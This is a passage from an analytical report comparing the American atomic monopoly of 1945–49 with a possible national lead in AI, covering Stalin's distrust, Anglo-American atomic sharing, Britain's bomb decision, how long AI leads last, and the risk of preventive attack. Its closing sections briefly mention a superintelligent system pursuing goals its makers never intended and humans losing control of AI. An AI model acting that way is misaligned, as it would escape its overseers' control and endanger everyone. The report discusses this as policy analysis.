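The rival also has to consider who will govern the holder later. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a hostile government will replace a benign one, the chance that this happens within twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

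| What the rival knows | Probability that the holder is benign today | Probability that it is benign and stays so for twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| A weak holder has not attacked | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| A strong holder has not attacked | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| The present government is certainly benign | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Even a rival who was certain of the president's good intentions would have little more than a one-in-three chance of twenty years without a hostile American government. That figure depends heavily on the chance of a hostile government coming to power in any given year. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years rises to 82 per cent. Voters might also remove a hostile government before it did any harm. Even so, a rival who trusted the president would still have reason to worry about his successors.

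For most of the monopoly, the United States resembled the weak holder, since it could not have won a war quickly. If Stalin knew how small the stockpile was, he would have found American restraint less impressive. He would have learned far more about American intentions if the United States had shown restraint when it was overwhelmingly strong, but by then he would have been at its mercy.

Rewarding good behaviour makes it harder to interpret. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that reliably returns favours gives even a hostile partner a reason to cooperate, so the partner's cooperation reveals less about its intentions. This is a problem for Stimson's maxim about trust. If the Americans had rewarded every sign of Soviet cooperation, they might have had more of it, but they would have found it harder to tell whether Stalin was sincere.

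The change of president in April 1945 showed how easily a government can lose track of its commitments. When Truman took office, he knew nothing of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, an agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. According to a note to the State Department's text of the agreement, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. This was a written promise to a close ally, less than a year old, so Stalin had little reason to expect that a promise made to him would fare better.

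Even if Truman was sincere, Stalin had reason to want a bomb as protection against future American presidents. The bomb took four years to build, so he could not wait to start until a hostile president had been elected. Since even a peaceful Soviet Union would have wanted this protection, Americans could learn little about Soviet intentions from the bomb project.

### Was Stalin beyond reassurance?

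A rival who starts at 0.6 is fairly open-minded, and Stalin probably was not. If he had started at 0.05, a strong holder's restraint would have raised the probability only to about 0.34, and a weak holder's restraint would hardly have changed it. If Lenin's theory had convinced him that all capitalist states were predators by nature, he would have started at zero, and no evidence could have changed his mind. When Byrnes suggested a treaty to keep Germany disarmed, Stalin replied that he saw three hostile motives in it, as one would expect from someone who started near zero.

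But Stalin could cooperate when he did not have to rely on anyone's good intentions. In autumn 1945 he accepted Truman's proposal that both armies leave Czechoslovakia at the same time, so each government could watch the other's soldiers go. The United States could have attempted something similar with atomic weapons by halting bomb production early and admitting Soviet observers. This might have eased some of the tension in the negotiations even if it did nothing to stop Stalin's own bomb programme.

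Stalin's personality may also explain less than it seems to. Offensive realists, a school of international relations theory, argue that states have to assume the worst about each other, whoever leads them. On that view, any Soviet leader would have built the bomb. Others think a well-meaning state can always find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed but is safe enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for its predictions about the direction of signals' effects. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the realist argument, though people in a laboratory face much lower stakes than states do.

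The Soviet case doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because Washington never made Stalin a generous offer. He would have built the bomb whether he was paranoid or reasonably worried that an election could change American policy.

### Washington's reasons for distrust

The Americans also had to trust Stalin before they could take any risk to reassure him. His conduct in Eastern Europe made that harder every year. In 1945 he was protecting pro-Soviet governments in Romania and Bulgaria. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia and he blockaded Berlin. Americans could reasonably think that Stalin would accept a halt in American bomb production without changing his behavior.

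By November 1948 this distrust was official policy. In a secret paper, NSC 20/4, the National Security Council (1948) told Truman that the Soviet leaders ultimately aimed to dominate the world. It estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months, though it thought the leaders were probably not planning a deliberate war against the United States. It also warned that "a deceptive change in Soviet tactics" might create a false sense of security. If Stalin had made a friendly gesture by then, Washington would probably have treated it much as he had treated Churchill's praise in 1945.

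The Council recognised that war might begin because Moscow misread American intentions, but none of the six kinds of measures it recommended was meant to correct such a mistake. They covered military readiness, internal security, the American economy, support for friendly countries, pressure on the Soviet system and informing the American public.

Soviet conduct is a good reason not to hand over the bombs, but a weaker one for not trying the more modest steps that Bohr and Stimson had proposed, when the quarrels over Eastern Europe were only beginning. Stimson knew that the Soviet Union was a police state and had worried about it throughout July, but he still recommended approaching Moscow directly in September.

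### When good intentions are themselves a threat

It is doubtful that Stalin would have been safe even if American intentions really were good, though the argument so far has assumed he would have been. Suppose the man with the guard dog is kind, and has heard the father next door shouting at his family. He does not want their house or garden, and he can truthfully promise never to set the dog on anyone. But he would like the children to be able to visit him, and he hopes that the father will change or that the family will stop putting up with him. The father therefore has good reason to build a higher fence, even if the children are delighted with their neighbor.

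Stalin ruled by secrecy and censorship as well as by force. Inspection could have helped American bombers find targets, and it would also have brought foreigners into towns where people had been told that everyone in the West lived badly. Bohr wanted to go further than inspection. In a memorandum for the Secretary of State in May 1948, he proposed that the United States offer full mutual openness, with each side given access to any information it wanted about conditions in the other. He added that a government which refused would be confessing that it lacked confidence in its own cause. The Soviet government probably did lack that confidence, which is why the offer would have alarmed it. In 1950 Bohr acknowledged that openness would demand greater changes from countries, such as the Soviet Union, that were building new social systems "in temporary seclusion".

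Stimson's September memorandum had a milder form of the same difficulty. He had given up on using the bomb to pressure the Soviet Union to liberalise, but he told Truman that closer cooperation on atomic energy would probably speed up liberalisation. If Stalin had understood this, he would have known that even the friendliest proposal in Washington came from a man who hoped it would help to transform his country.

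The official statements of American aims were more alarming. In August 1948, the State Department's planning staff drafted *NSC 20/1*, *U.S. Objectives with Respect to Russia*, for the National Security Council. It set two goals: to reduce Soviet power until it no longer threatened international stability, and to change the theory and practice of Soviet foreign relations. The staff hoped to achieve both without war, and stated that overthrowing the Soviet government was not an American aim in peacetime.

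NSC 20/4, whose conclusions Truman approved on 24 November, kept both goals but called for a change only in the conduct of the government in power, not in its theory. The methods were still drastic from Moscow's point of view. The United States was to encourage Eastern European countries to become independent and to place "the maximum strain on the Soviet structure of power". It was also to support attitudes among the Russian peoples that might modify Soviet behaviour and revive the national life of groups able and determined to win independence.

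Someone in Washington could approve all of this and believe that the United States did not want to conquer or exploit anybody. Poles and Czechs might well have agreed. But a benevolent holder can still want things that a dictator would not survive. If Stalin had obtained the paper and believed every word, he would have had more reason to want a bomb.

NSC 20/4 cannot explain what Stalin did in August 1945, because the Council wrote it three years later, during the Berlin blockade and after many quarrels, partly in response to Soviet behaviour. It does show how a government that thought well of itself came to define its aims while it still had the monopoly. The Soviet test did not make those aims more modest. In October 1949, the National Security Council's *NSC 58 on Policy towards Eastern Europe* (1949) said the time was right to put more emphasis on the offensive against Soviet influence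 there. The following April, the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950) called the idea of freedom "peculiarly and intolerably subversive of the idea of slavery". This was meant as praise for freedom, but Stalin could have agreed that the American idea of it was subversive.

To remove this fear, the United States would have had to promise to leave the Soviet dictatorship alone, and probably its control of Eastern Europe as well. A government that cared about the people living there had good reasons to refuse. Even if Truman had made the promise, the next president could have taken it back.

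## Did America's allies trust its monopoly?

America's allies do not seem to have feared that it would bomb them. They worried more that it would withdraw its troops and leave them to face the Soviet army alone. Most could only ask them to stay, but Britain also had the scientists to build its own bomb, and in January 1947 a handful of ministers secretly decided to do so.

The allies make a useful comparison because they lived with the same American weapon as Stalin did but had far fewer quarrels with the United States. The man with the guard dog, from the earlier example, might have an old friend across the road who helped him raise it. The friend doesn't expect the dog to bite him, but he may worry about losing its protection, because there have been burglaries in the street, he has no dog of his own, and the man sometimes talks of moving away.

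### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

Britain merged its atomic project with the American one under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in Quebec on 19 August 1943. The two countries promised secrecy and agreed never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent (Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, 1943, reproduces the opening). This formally gave Britain a veto over the weapon. On 1 July 1945, Churchill consented to its use against Japan by initialling a minute. Denis Rickett, a British official who worked on atomic policy, recalls in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Churchill thought it inconceivable to refuse.

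The Quebec terms on sharing information were looser. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, quotes them at length. Scientists working on the same problems would share everything, but the governments would decide case by case what to exchange about large plants. Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain should have after the war. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire of September 1944 went further, calling for full military and commercial collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it.

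In November 1945 Attlee went to Washington, where he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what this meant. The British wanted to know how to build reactors that made plutonium, but American officials did not want such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The Americans also argued that the UN Charter might require them to register any new agreement publicly, which could upset the talks on international control.

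Attlee complained to Truman that the Americans held the practical knowledge because Britain had stopped its own work for the sake of the war. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. The Quebec Agreement gave him some support, since it had never promised an unlimited exchange of information about plants. His reading is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park text, which plainly included military work.

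### How Congress ended the sharing

Congress made the argument largely irrelevant. Senator McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But by the time Truman signed it in August 1946, Brown writes, passing on restricted data, even about civilian work, could carry the death penalty. The McMahon Act made no exception for Britain.

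The administration had not told Congress about the wartime agreements. In WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a British diplomat who spent years trying to restore the collaboration says some senators were very upset when they found out. He doubts that telling them earlier would have changed much, because so many members of Congress believed atomic energy was an American secret they could keep.

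Britain therefore lost most of what Roosevelt had promised, and this did not require ill will in Washington. Roosevelt had died, Truman took a narrower view of the bargain, and Congress had never agreed to it. The commitment problem arose here between close allies, though it is usually discussed as a problem between rivals. In June 1947 Bevin told the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, that people in London felt the United States had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. As Douglas reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947), he could only answer that his government had to obey its own law.

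Cooperation continued where the Americans needed it, especially in obtaining uranium. From July 1946 the United States and Britain split new supplies of ore equally, and Britain soon had far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened negotiations in late 1947 partly to gain access to the British stock. Under the arrangement of 7 January 1948, the United States received most of the ore and Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted.

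The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, and so ended Britain's formal right to veto an American atomic attack. A government very afraid of what the Americans might do with the bomb would have been reluctant to give up this right. But ministers may have thought it was worth little, since no president was likely to let the British stop him in an emergency.

### The decision to build a British bomb

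British ministers began moving towards a bomb before the McMahon Act. On 28 August 1945 Attlee wrote to a small committee of colleagues that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". In December, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, the committee authorised a reactor to produce plutonium. The Act made it clear that Britain would have to work alone, but it cannot have been the original reason for the work.

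Attlee also hoped at this time that no country would need such weapons. *Clement Attlee and the bomb* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes a letter in which he told Truman that the danger called for "acts of faith", including towards the Soviet Union. Bevin told the Cabinet that Britain had little to lose by telling the Russians how the bomb was made. Both men became more doubtful within months. Attlee seems to have been sincere both about international control and about preparing for its failure. A foreign government watching the reactor being built could not have told which outcome he expected.

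The project nearly stopped in October 1946, when Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, argued that Britain could not afford the £30–40 million needed for a uranium separation plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, overcame their objections. He supposedly said that he did not want any successor to be "talked at" by an American Secretary of State as James Byrnes had just talked at him, and that Britain must have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

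Michael Perrin, an official, recalled these words on BBC television in 1982, and the minutes contain nothing so colourful. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* places the Union Jack remark at the October meeting, whereas *The impression is growing… that the United States is hard* (Folly, 2012) connects the complaint about Byrnes with the final decision in January. Even if Perrin embellished the wording, Bevin did resent the Americans. In March 1947 he wrote a six-page letter blaming Britain's economic troubles largely on them, as they had abruptly cut off their wartime aid in 1945.

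Attlee and five other ministers formally decided to build a British bomb on 8 January 1947, in a committee that met only once. Dalton and Cripps were not there. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), by a Foreign Office historian, notes that the ministers knew Britain could not afford the programme and went ahead against American wishes. Parliament learned of it in May 1948, when the Minister of Defence mentioned atomic weapons in a single sentence about research and declined to say more. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

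### Abandonment, standing and abuse

The best military reason for Britain to build its own bomb was that the United States had not promised to protect it with American ones. In January 1947 the North Atlantic Treaty was more than two years away. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, concluded that Britain could be sure of having an atomic deterrent only if it made one. The diplomat interviewed by WGBH remembers constant worry in London that the Americans would withdraw from Europe, as they had after the First World War.

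Bevin's remark about Byrnes suggests a different motive, which was to make the Americans take Britain seriously. Attlee felt this too, and in November 1946 he warned Bevin not to let the Americans think Britain could not manage without them. Michael Quinlan, a former head of the Ministry of Defence, read the Cabinet papers on the bomb from 1945 onwards and found much about prestige, influence in Washington and a seat at disarmament talks. But his *Introduction* reports "scarcely any trace" of the idea that a great nation should never put its ultimate trust in anyone else.

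Quinlan's finding need not contradict Gowing's. British ministers could believe that the Americans would probably come to Britain's defence and still think this too uncertain to rely on when deciding whether to build a bomb, which would take five years.

There is little evidence that British ministers feared the United States would attack Britain or threaten it with atomic weapons. Time reported in November 1945 that Churchill and Bevin had urged the House of Commons to accept a temporary American monopoly on making the bomb. Rickett thought a permanent American monopoly would have been "the most stable situation", though he was speaking decades later, after a long and successful alliance. Bevin complained that Americans were throwing their weight about, but he wanted to be treated as an equal, and his remedy was a stronger voice in the alliance.

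The British were more afraid that the Americans would be reckless towards someone else. This became obvious only after the monopoly ended. In November 1950, after China entered the Korean War, Truman gave reporters the impression that he might use the bomb there, and Attlee flew to Washington for reassurance. The two men spoke alone and announced that neither would use the bomb without consulting the other. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, knew that Congress would never accept this. Officials found vaguer wording that let Attlee tell the Commons he was satisfied and Truman tell Congress he had promised little.

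Even in that crisis, the British also feared abandonment. According to Time's *An Airplane Named Cathay*, nearly all British leaders worried that a war with China would leave the United States unable to defend Europe. But fear of American rashness grew, and in June 1954 the British Chiefs of Staff briefed Churchill on the danger that the Americans would start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union. By then, one argument for British nuclear weapons was that they would help Britain restrain its ally. Even an ally that does not fear for itself may want some control over what the stronger country does to others.

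### Why Western Europe asked for protection

No other West European country was in a position to build a bomb in the 1940s, and most of their governments wanted more American involvement. Bevin tried to build an alliance that the Americans could join. Britain signed a treaty with France at Dunkirk in March 1947 and another with France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg at Brussels a year later. All five signed the North Atlantic Treaty with the United States in April 1949. Holloway thinks the bomb made the Americans more willing to take on this commitment because it gave them confidence. The treaty promised the allies help but didn't give them a vote on how the United States used the bomb.

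The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation" in a 1986 article. He used "empire" loosely, for a system in which one country has far more influence than the rest. He argued that European governments had repeatedly asked the United States to extend its influence, first through loans and economic aid and then through a military guarantee, whereas Stalin had largely imposed his on Eastern Europe. Lundestad thought the United States also had its own reasons for getting involved.

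American policy during the first decade of the Cold War fits this description quite well. *Stuck Onshore*, an article on the failure of American plans to withdraw, shows that successive administrations wanted to build up France and West Germany until they could hold off the Soviet Union without American troops. The allies obstructed these plans, partly because they feared that Moscow would attack while West Germany was still rearming. But a country that is nearly bankrupt, with a Soviet army a few hundred miles away, is not entirely free when it invites the Americans in, and the large communist parties in France and Italy would not have invited them at all.

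The American political scientist John Ikenberry tried to explain in *After Victory* (2001) why weaker countries tolerated so much American power. He argued that they feared a leading state would dominate or abandon them. Such a state could reduce both fears by joining institutions that limited its freedom and made it harder to leave. It would give up some immediate gains in return for an order that others would still support when its lead had shrunk. Ikenberry thought American democracy helped, because allies could follow its debates and lobby its officials.

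Ikenberry's argument fits the Anglo-American atomic quarrel poorly. The same open system of government let Congress cancel a promise that two presidents had made in different forms. British diplomats did not lobby much against the McMahon Act, because that would have meant going behind the backs of the White House and the State Department. A joint committee on atomic energy already existed, but it could not hold the Americans to their promise. The argument works better for NATO, where the promise was public and the Senate had approved it.

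Realists reply that a common enemy explains the alliance more simply. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states join together against the country that threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. The United States had the bomb but was an ocean away and wanted to bring its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had an army in the middle of Germany. The timing supports the realists, because the Brussels treaty followed the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia by less than a month and the North Atlantic Treaty came during the Berlin blockade. NATO's survival after the Soviet Union collapsed is better evidence for Ikenberry, but it does little to explain why frightened governments signed in 1949.

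If the realists are mostly right about 1949, we can learn little from Western Europe's trust about how the United States could have reassured Stalin. The allies accepted the monopoly because it protected them from the Soviet Union, a benefit nobody could have offered the Soviet Union itself. Institutions might have eased Stalin's fear of domination, but he did not share the allies' fear that the Americans would leave, since he hoped they would.

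The British decision is more informative because Britain shared an enemy with the United States, had helped to build the bomb and did not expect to be its target, yet still wanted its own. This makes the Soviet bomb look less like a product of Stalin's paranoia. Not every ally made the same choice. France tested a bomb in 1960 despite belonging to NATO, but Canada never built one, although it had taken part in the wartime project and had its own reactor. Canada had less reason to worry about abandonment, because the United States could hardly defend itself without defending Canada too.

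## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for how governments behave. Britain trusted the United States and still lost most of what Roosevelt had promised, because he died and Congress had never agreed to it. A promise about AI could fail in the same way. The comparison is weaker for the technology itself, because a lead in AI can change hands within weeks and its holder might be able to use it without destroying a city.

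Some people in Washington have treated AI and the atomic bomb as nearly the same problem. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as very capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation and argues against it, on the grounds that a race could end with a rival ahead, with a war, or with humans losing control of the AI. Truman and Stalin had to worry about the first two dangers but not the third.

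### How bombs and AI systems differ

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven ways in which nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. They do not say how each would affect a frightened rival, so the last column of the table is this report's own judgement.

| Feature | Atomic bombs in the 1940s | AI | A rival's fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments paid for and controlled the work | Private companies do most of it | Lower, unless the state takes over |
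| Secrecy | Closely guarded, though the basic science was known | More public and international | Lower |
| Spread | A few sites, with uncertain economic value | In use across the economy, and easier to enter | Lower |
| Visibility of the danger | Obvious after Hiroshima | Subtle, and can sound fantastic | Lower at first |
| Safety | Accidents fairly manageable | Harder, because the systems adapt | Higher |
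| Verification | Tests detectable from outside | Little to see from outside | Higher |
| Strategic value | Levels off | No obvious limit | Higher |

Truman could order the Atomic Energy Commission to hand its bombs to the military, but no president has that kind of control over the models at OpenAI or Google. A rival may find this mildly reassuring, since a company has no army. But the rival also has to consider what the government would do in an emergency. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China starts attacking American AI projects.

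The leading AI companies have become less open about their best models since Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, but they are still nowhere near as secretive as the Manhattan Project. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race, and they do not think China is obviously racing towards superintelligence either.

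Hiroshima did more than years of spy reports to make Stalin take the bomb seriously. Similarly, Delaney thinks Chinese spies might learn exactly what American companies were building and Beijing might still misjudge what the technology could do. He adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt keeps a rival calm, but the rival may suddenly become alarmed when the leader is already well ahead.

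Washington learned of the first Soviet bomb from fallout in air samples, but a company that trains a powerful model leaves no fallout. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are often misleading. They worry that two governments could each think they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. A weaker country could also greatly overestimate the leader's strength, whereas Stalin seems to have known at least that the American stockpile was small.

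The most frightening difference is probably in strategic value. Once a country can be sure of hitting back after an attack, more bombs add little to its safety, so the Soviet Union could answer the American monopoly without ever matching the American arsenal. But if the leading country's AI kept gaining new abilities, and gained them faster over time, a rival would be little safer for having a weaker system of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value would stop growing, though they do not claim that it will grow forever.

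AI also gives a rival a reason for fear that does not depend on the holder's character. A superintelligent system might pursue goals its makers never intended and endanger everyone, including the country that built it. A rival that trusted the holder and its successors to keep their promises could therefore still want to stop the project.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how 1946 differs from today. The diplomats of 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and knew what the bomb had done to two cities. Their governments were recent allies, but had incompatible economic systems and knew much less about each other than great powers do now. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's powers have more interests in common, which was easier to believe when their paper was published in 2021 than it is now. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a war over Taiwan more likely, because so many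 of the world's advanced chips come from there.

### How long does a lead in AI last?

The atomic monopoly lasted 1,505 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of the top AI model between February 2024 and June 2026. Models held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, first place would have changed hands about thirty times during the monopoly.

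This count makes a country's lead look shorter than it is, because Beijing is no better off when one American company overtakes another. The gap between the best models and the best open ones, which anyone can download and run, is a better measure of what a rival state can obtain. Edwards and Emberson put it at four months in May 2026. That figure covers only the models the public can see, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers would be further ahead than any ranking showed.

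On these figures, a rival has far less to fear from a lead in AI than Stalin had from the atomic monopoly. A country that expects to have an equally good model within a few months can tolerate being behind until then. It has no need to start a war and may not even need a crash programme.

Theft would also help a follower in AI more than it helped the Soviet Union. Fuchs told Moscow how to set off a plutonium bomb, but Kurchatov still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, would have the finished product and could run it as soon as he had enough chips. Delaney thinks such thefts could prevent a large lead from opening at all. The main objection, which he notes, is that China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with the same model.

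Chips would then be the scarce ingredient, as Groves wrongly believed uranium was. Rivals cannot find advanced chips by prospecting, as they could uranium, so this limit may last longer. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### Why a few weeks could matter

A short lead would matter much more if AI could do most of the work of improving AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies progress at the same speed and one is seven weeks ahead. The leader then automates its research and works ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point seven weeks later, the leader has made seventy weeks of progress at the old speed, so the gap in ability has grown tenfold even though the lag in time is unchanged. If the follower had started four months behind, the gap would have grown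 to more than three years of ordinary progress, nearly as long as the atomic monopoly lasted.

The result depends on how much faster the research becomes. Suppose AI speeds up only the thinking and programming, which take 70 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent is still spent waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI did its part instantly, the research would be only about 3.3 times as fast, and the seven weeks would become twenty-three.

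There is some evidence that the process has begun. Rendall and colleagues argue that it may be in its early stage, because AI coding agents play a crucial role in building new AI. They also report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey shows that many specialists take the idea seriously, but they were guessing about something nobody had observed. Delaney adds a physical argument that chips and algorithms can still improve a great deal.

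Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. Progress has also been fairly steady so far, and Delaney would find a sudden jump surprising. The changes in which company has the best model are mild evidence against a large effect on AI research up to June 2026, because a company whose model greatly sped up its own research should have pulled away from the others. This does not rule out a large effect later, since AI might help only modestly until it can do nearly all of the work.

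Delaney also points out that China may not notice very fast AI progress in time to respond, and that slow progress may never put the United States far enough ahead to dominate anyone. If the change took months or a few years, a rival would have both time and a reason to act.

### Could a holder use its lead without mass killing?

The American war plans of the 1940s relied on destroying cities. Truman and many of his officials recoiled from starting such a war, partly because it could kill millions of people. A lead in AI might give a government more ways to get what it wanted. In Delaney's account, the leader could interfere with a rival's AI projects while building an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military advantage. A government that would never bomb Shanghai might be willing to do this, and might think of it as ordinary competition.

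Some of these methods would also be hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. A country that feared the leader in AI might therefore not know whether it had already been attacked, whereas Stalin could be sure that no American bomb had fallen on a Soviet city, even if he could infer little from that about American intentions.

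China and Russia, however, already have nuclear weapons, a protection that Stalin lacked. A rival that wanted to dictate terms to them would first have to disable those weapons or be willing to lose some of its own cities. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing could get through. But James Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem appeared earlier, argues in his chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that governments could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Delaney also thinks nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome. A country can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, and an attempt to block every missile would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for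 retaliation.

He also distinguishes an advantage that makes victory almost certain from one that allows victory at almost no cost. The United States might gain the first kind over China and still leave it alone, because a confrontation would disrupt trade and divert resources from a booming economy. The atomic monopoly gave the United States neither kind of advantage.

A nuclear-armed country therefore has less reason than Stalin had to fear a sudden attack by a holder of decisive advantage in AI, and more reason to fear that its nuclear weapons will gradually stop protecting it, perhaps without its knowledge. A country with no nuclear weapons would lack even this temporary protection.

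### Would anyone go to war over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether the prospect of AGI could lead to preventive war. It considers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

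RAND later published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). Conflict here includes extreme demands that a stronger rival makes without going to war.

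These variables mostly point towards peace for the United States before 1949. Americans expected a large shift, but many officials thought it was years away. They had no good evidence that bombing would destroy the Soviet atomic plants, and they expected to lose Western Europe in a war with the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell thought a later war was very likely, while Kennan did not. A government in that position would probably not attack, and the Truman administration did not.

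The finding about monopolies also fits the 1940s. The people who called for preventive war were on the American side and wanted to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Stalin had at least as much reason to dislike the monopoly, but he responded by building his own bomb rather than attacking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had no means of destroying the American bomb factories. By contrast, in a contest over AI, the United States and China could each do the other terrible harm.

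There are probably more general reasons why a country that held a monopoly would be readier to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. The holder would know that the technology worked, while the other country would have to risk war over a forecast. The holder's AI might also give it better weapons for an attack. If so, a weaker country would be in most danger while it was catching up, and a promise not to conquer it would be worth little unless it also covered that period.

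RAND's researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the first country to get it to stay ahead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which Americans discussed how their government should respond to AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. The board that evaluated the Bikini tests had wanted to take a similar shortcut in 1947.

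People can hold such beliefs without good evidence, as Russell and Burnham did about the bomb. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that an all-out race driven by expectations of a lasting first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack, whoever is ahead. RAND's study of preventive attack similarly suggests spreading data centres out and hardening them, so that a rival would gain less by hitting a few.

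Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the other side's programme. And it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless.

The third reason is the strongest, and has no parallel in the late 1940s, when only one side had the bomb. The first is already weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may not have superintelligence in mind, but he does think the contest matters. They also accept that leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack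 in a crisis that had begun over something else.

Governments could also attack AI projects by means short of war. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so it could hardly have sabotaged Kurchatov's reactor. China could try to disrupt American data centres with cyberattacks, or hire criminals to cut their cables. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and they do not contradict RAND's low probability of war, since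 most of the attacks he expects would fall well short of it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, is more doubtful about such threats. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that nobody can say what level of progress should trigger one. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in places that are fairly easy to damage. Both may be right if an attacker could delay an AI programme for some months but not end it. American bombers had much the same limitation in 1949.

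### The limits of a single case

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the monopoly, but one peaceful outcome is very weak evidence that the next would be peaceful too. Suppose someone knows nothing about the chance of war in such a situation and treats every probability from zero to one as equally likely. Their estimate would start at one half, and one case without war would lower it only to one third.

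The outcome might also have been different for reasons that had little to do with the bomb. Roosevelt might have lived, Stalin might have died in 1945, or an American plane on the way to Berlin might have been shot down. This is why Zaidi and Dafoe prefer to study the decisions within the episode, which show, for example, how Groves came to believe in a long monopoly and why Stalin refused even small concessions. An official today could make the same mistakes for the same reasons, whether or not war followed.

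Even this method cannot show how much of Truman's restraint came from his dislike of striking first and how much from having too few bombs. We can't know whether his dislike alone would have restrained him in 1948 if he had had two hundred more bombs. That question matters most for AI, because an AI leader might have the means that Truman lacked.

The United States, the only holder in this case, was a democracy that had just won a war and wanted to bring its soldiers home. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence of how a dictatorship would behave with a decisive advantage, or of what would happen if two companies in the same country shared the lead.

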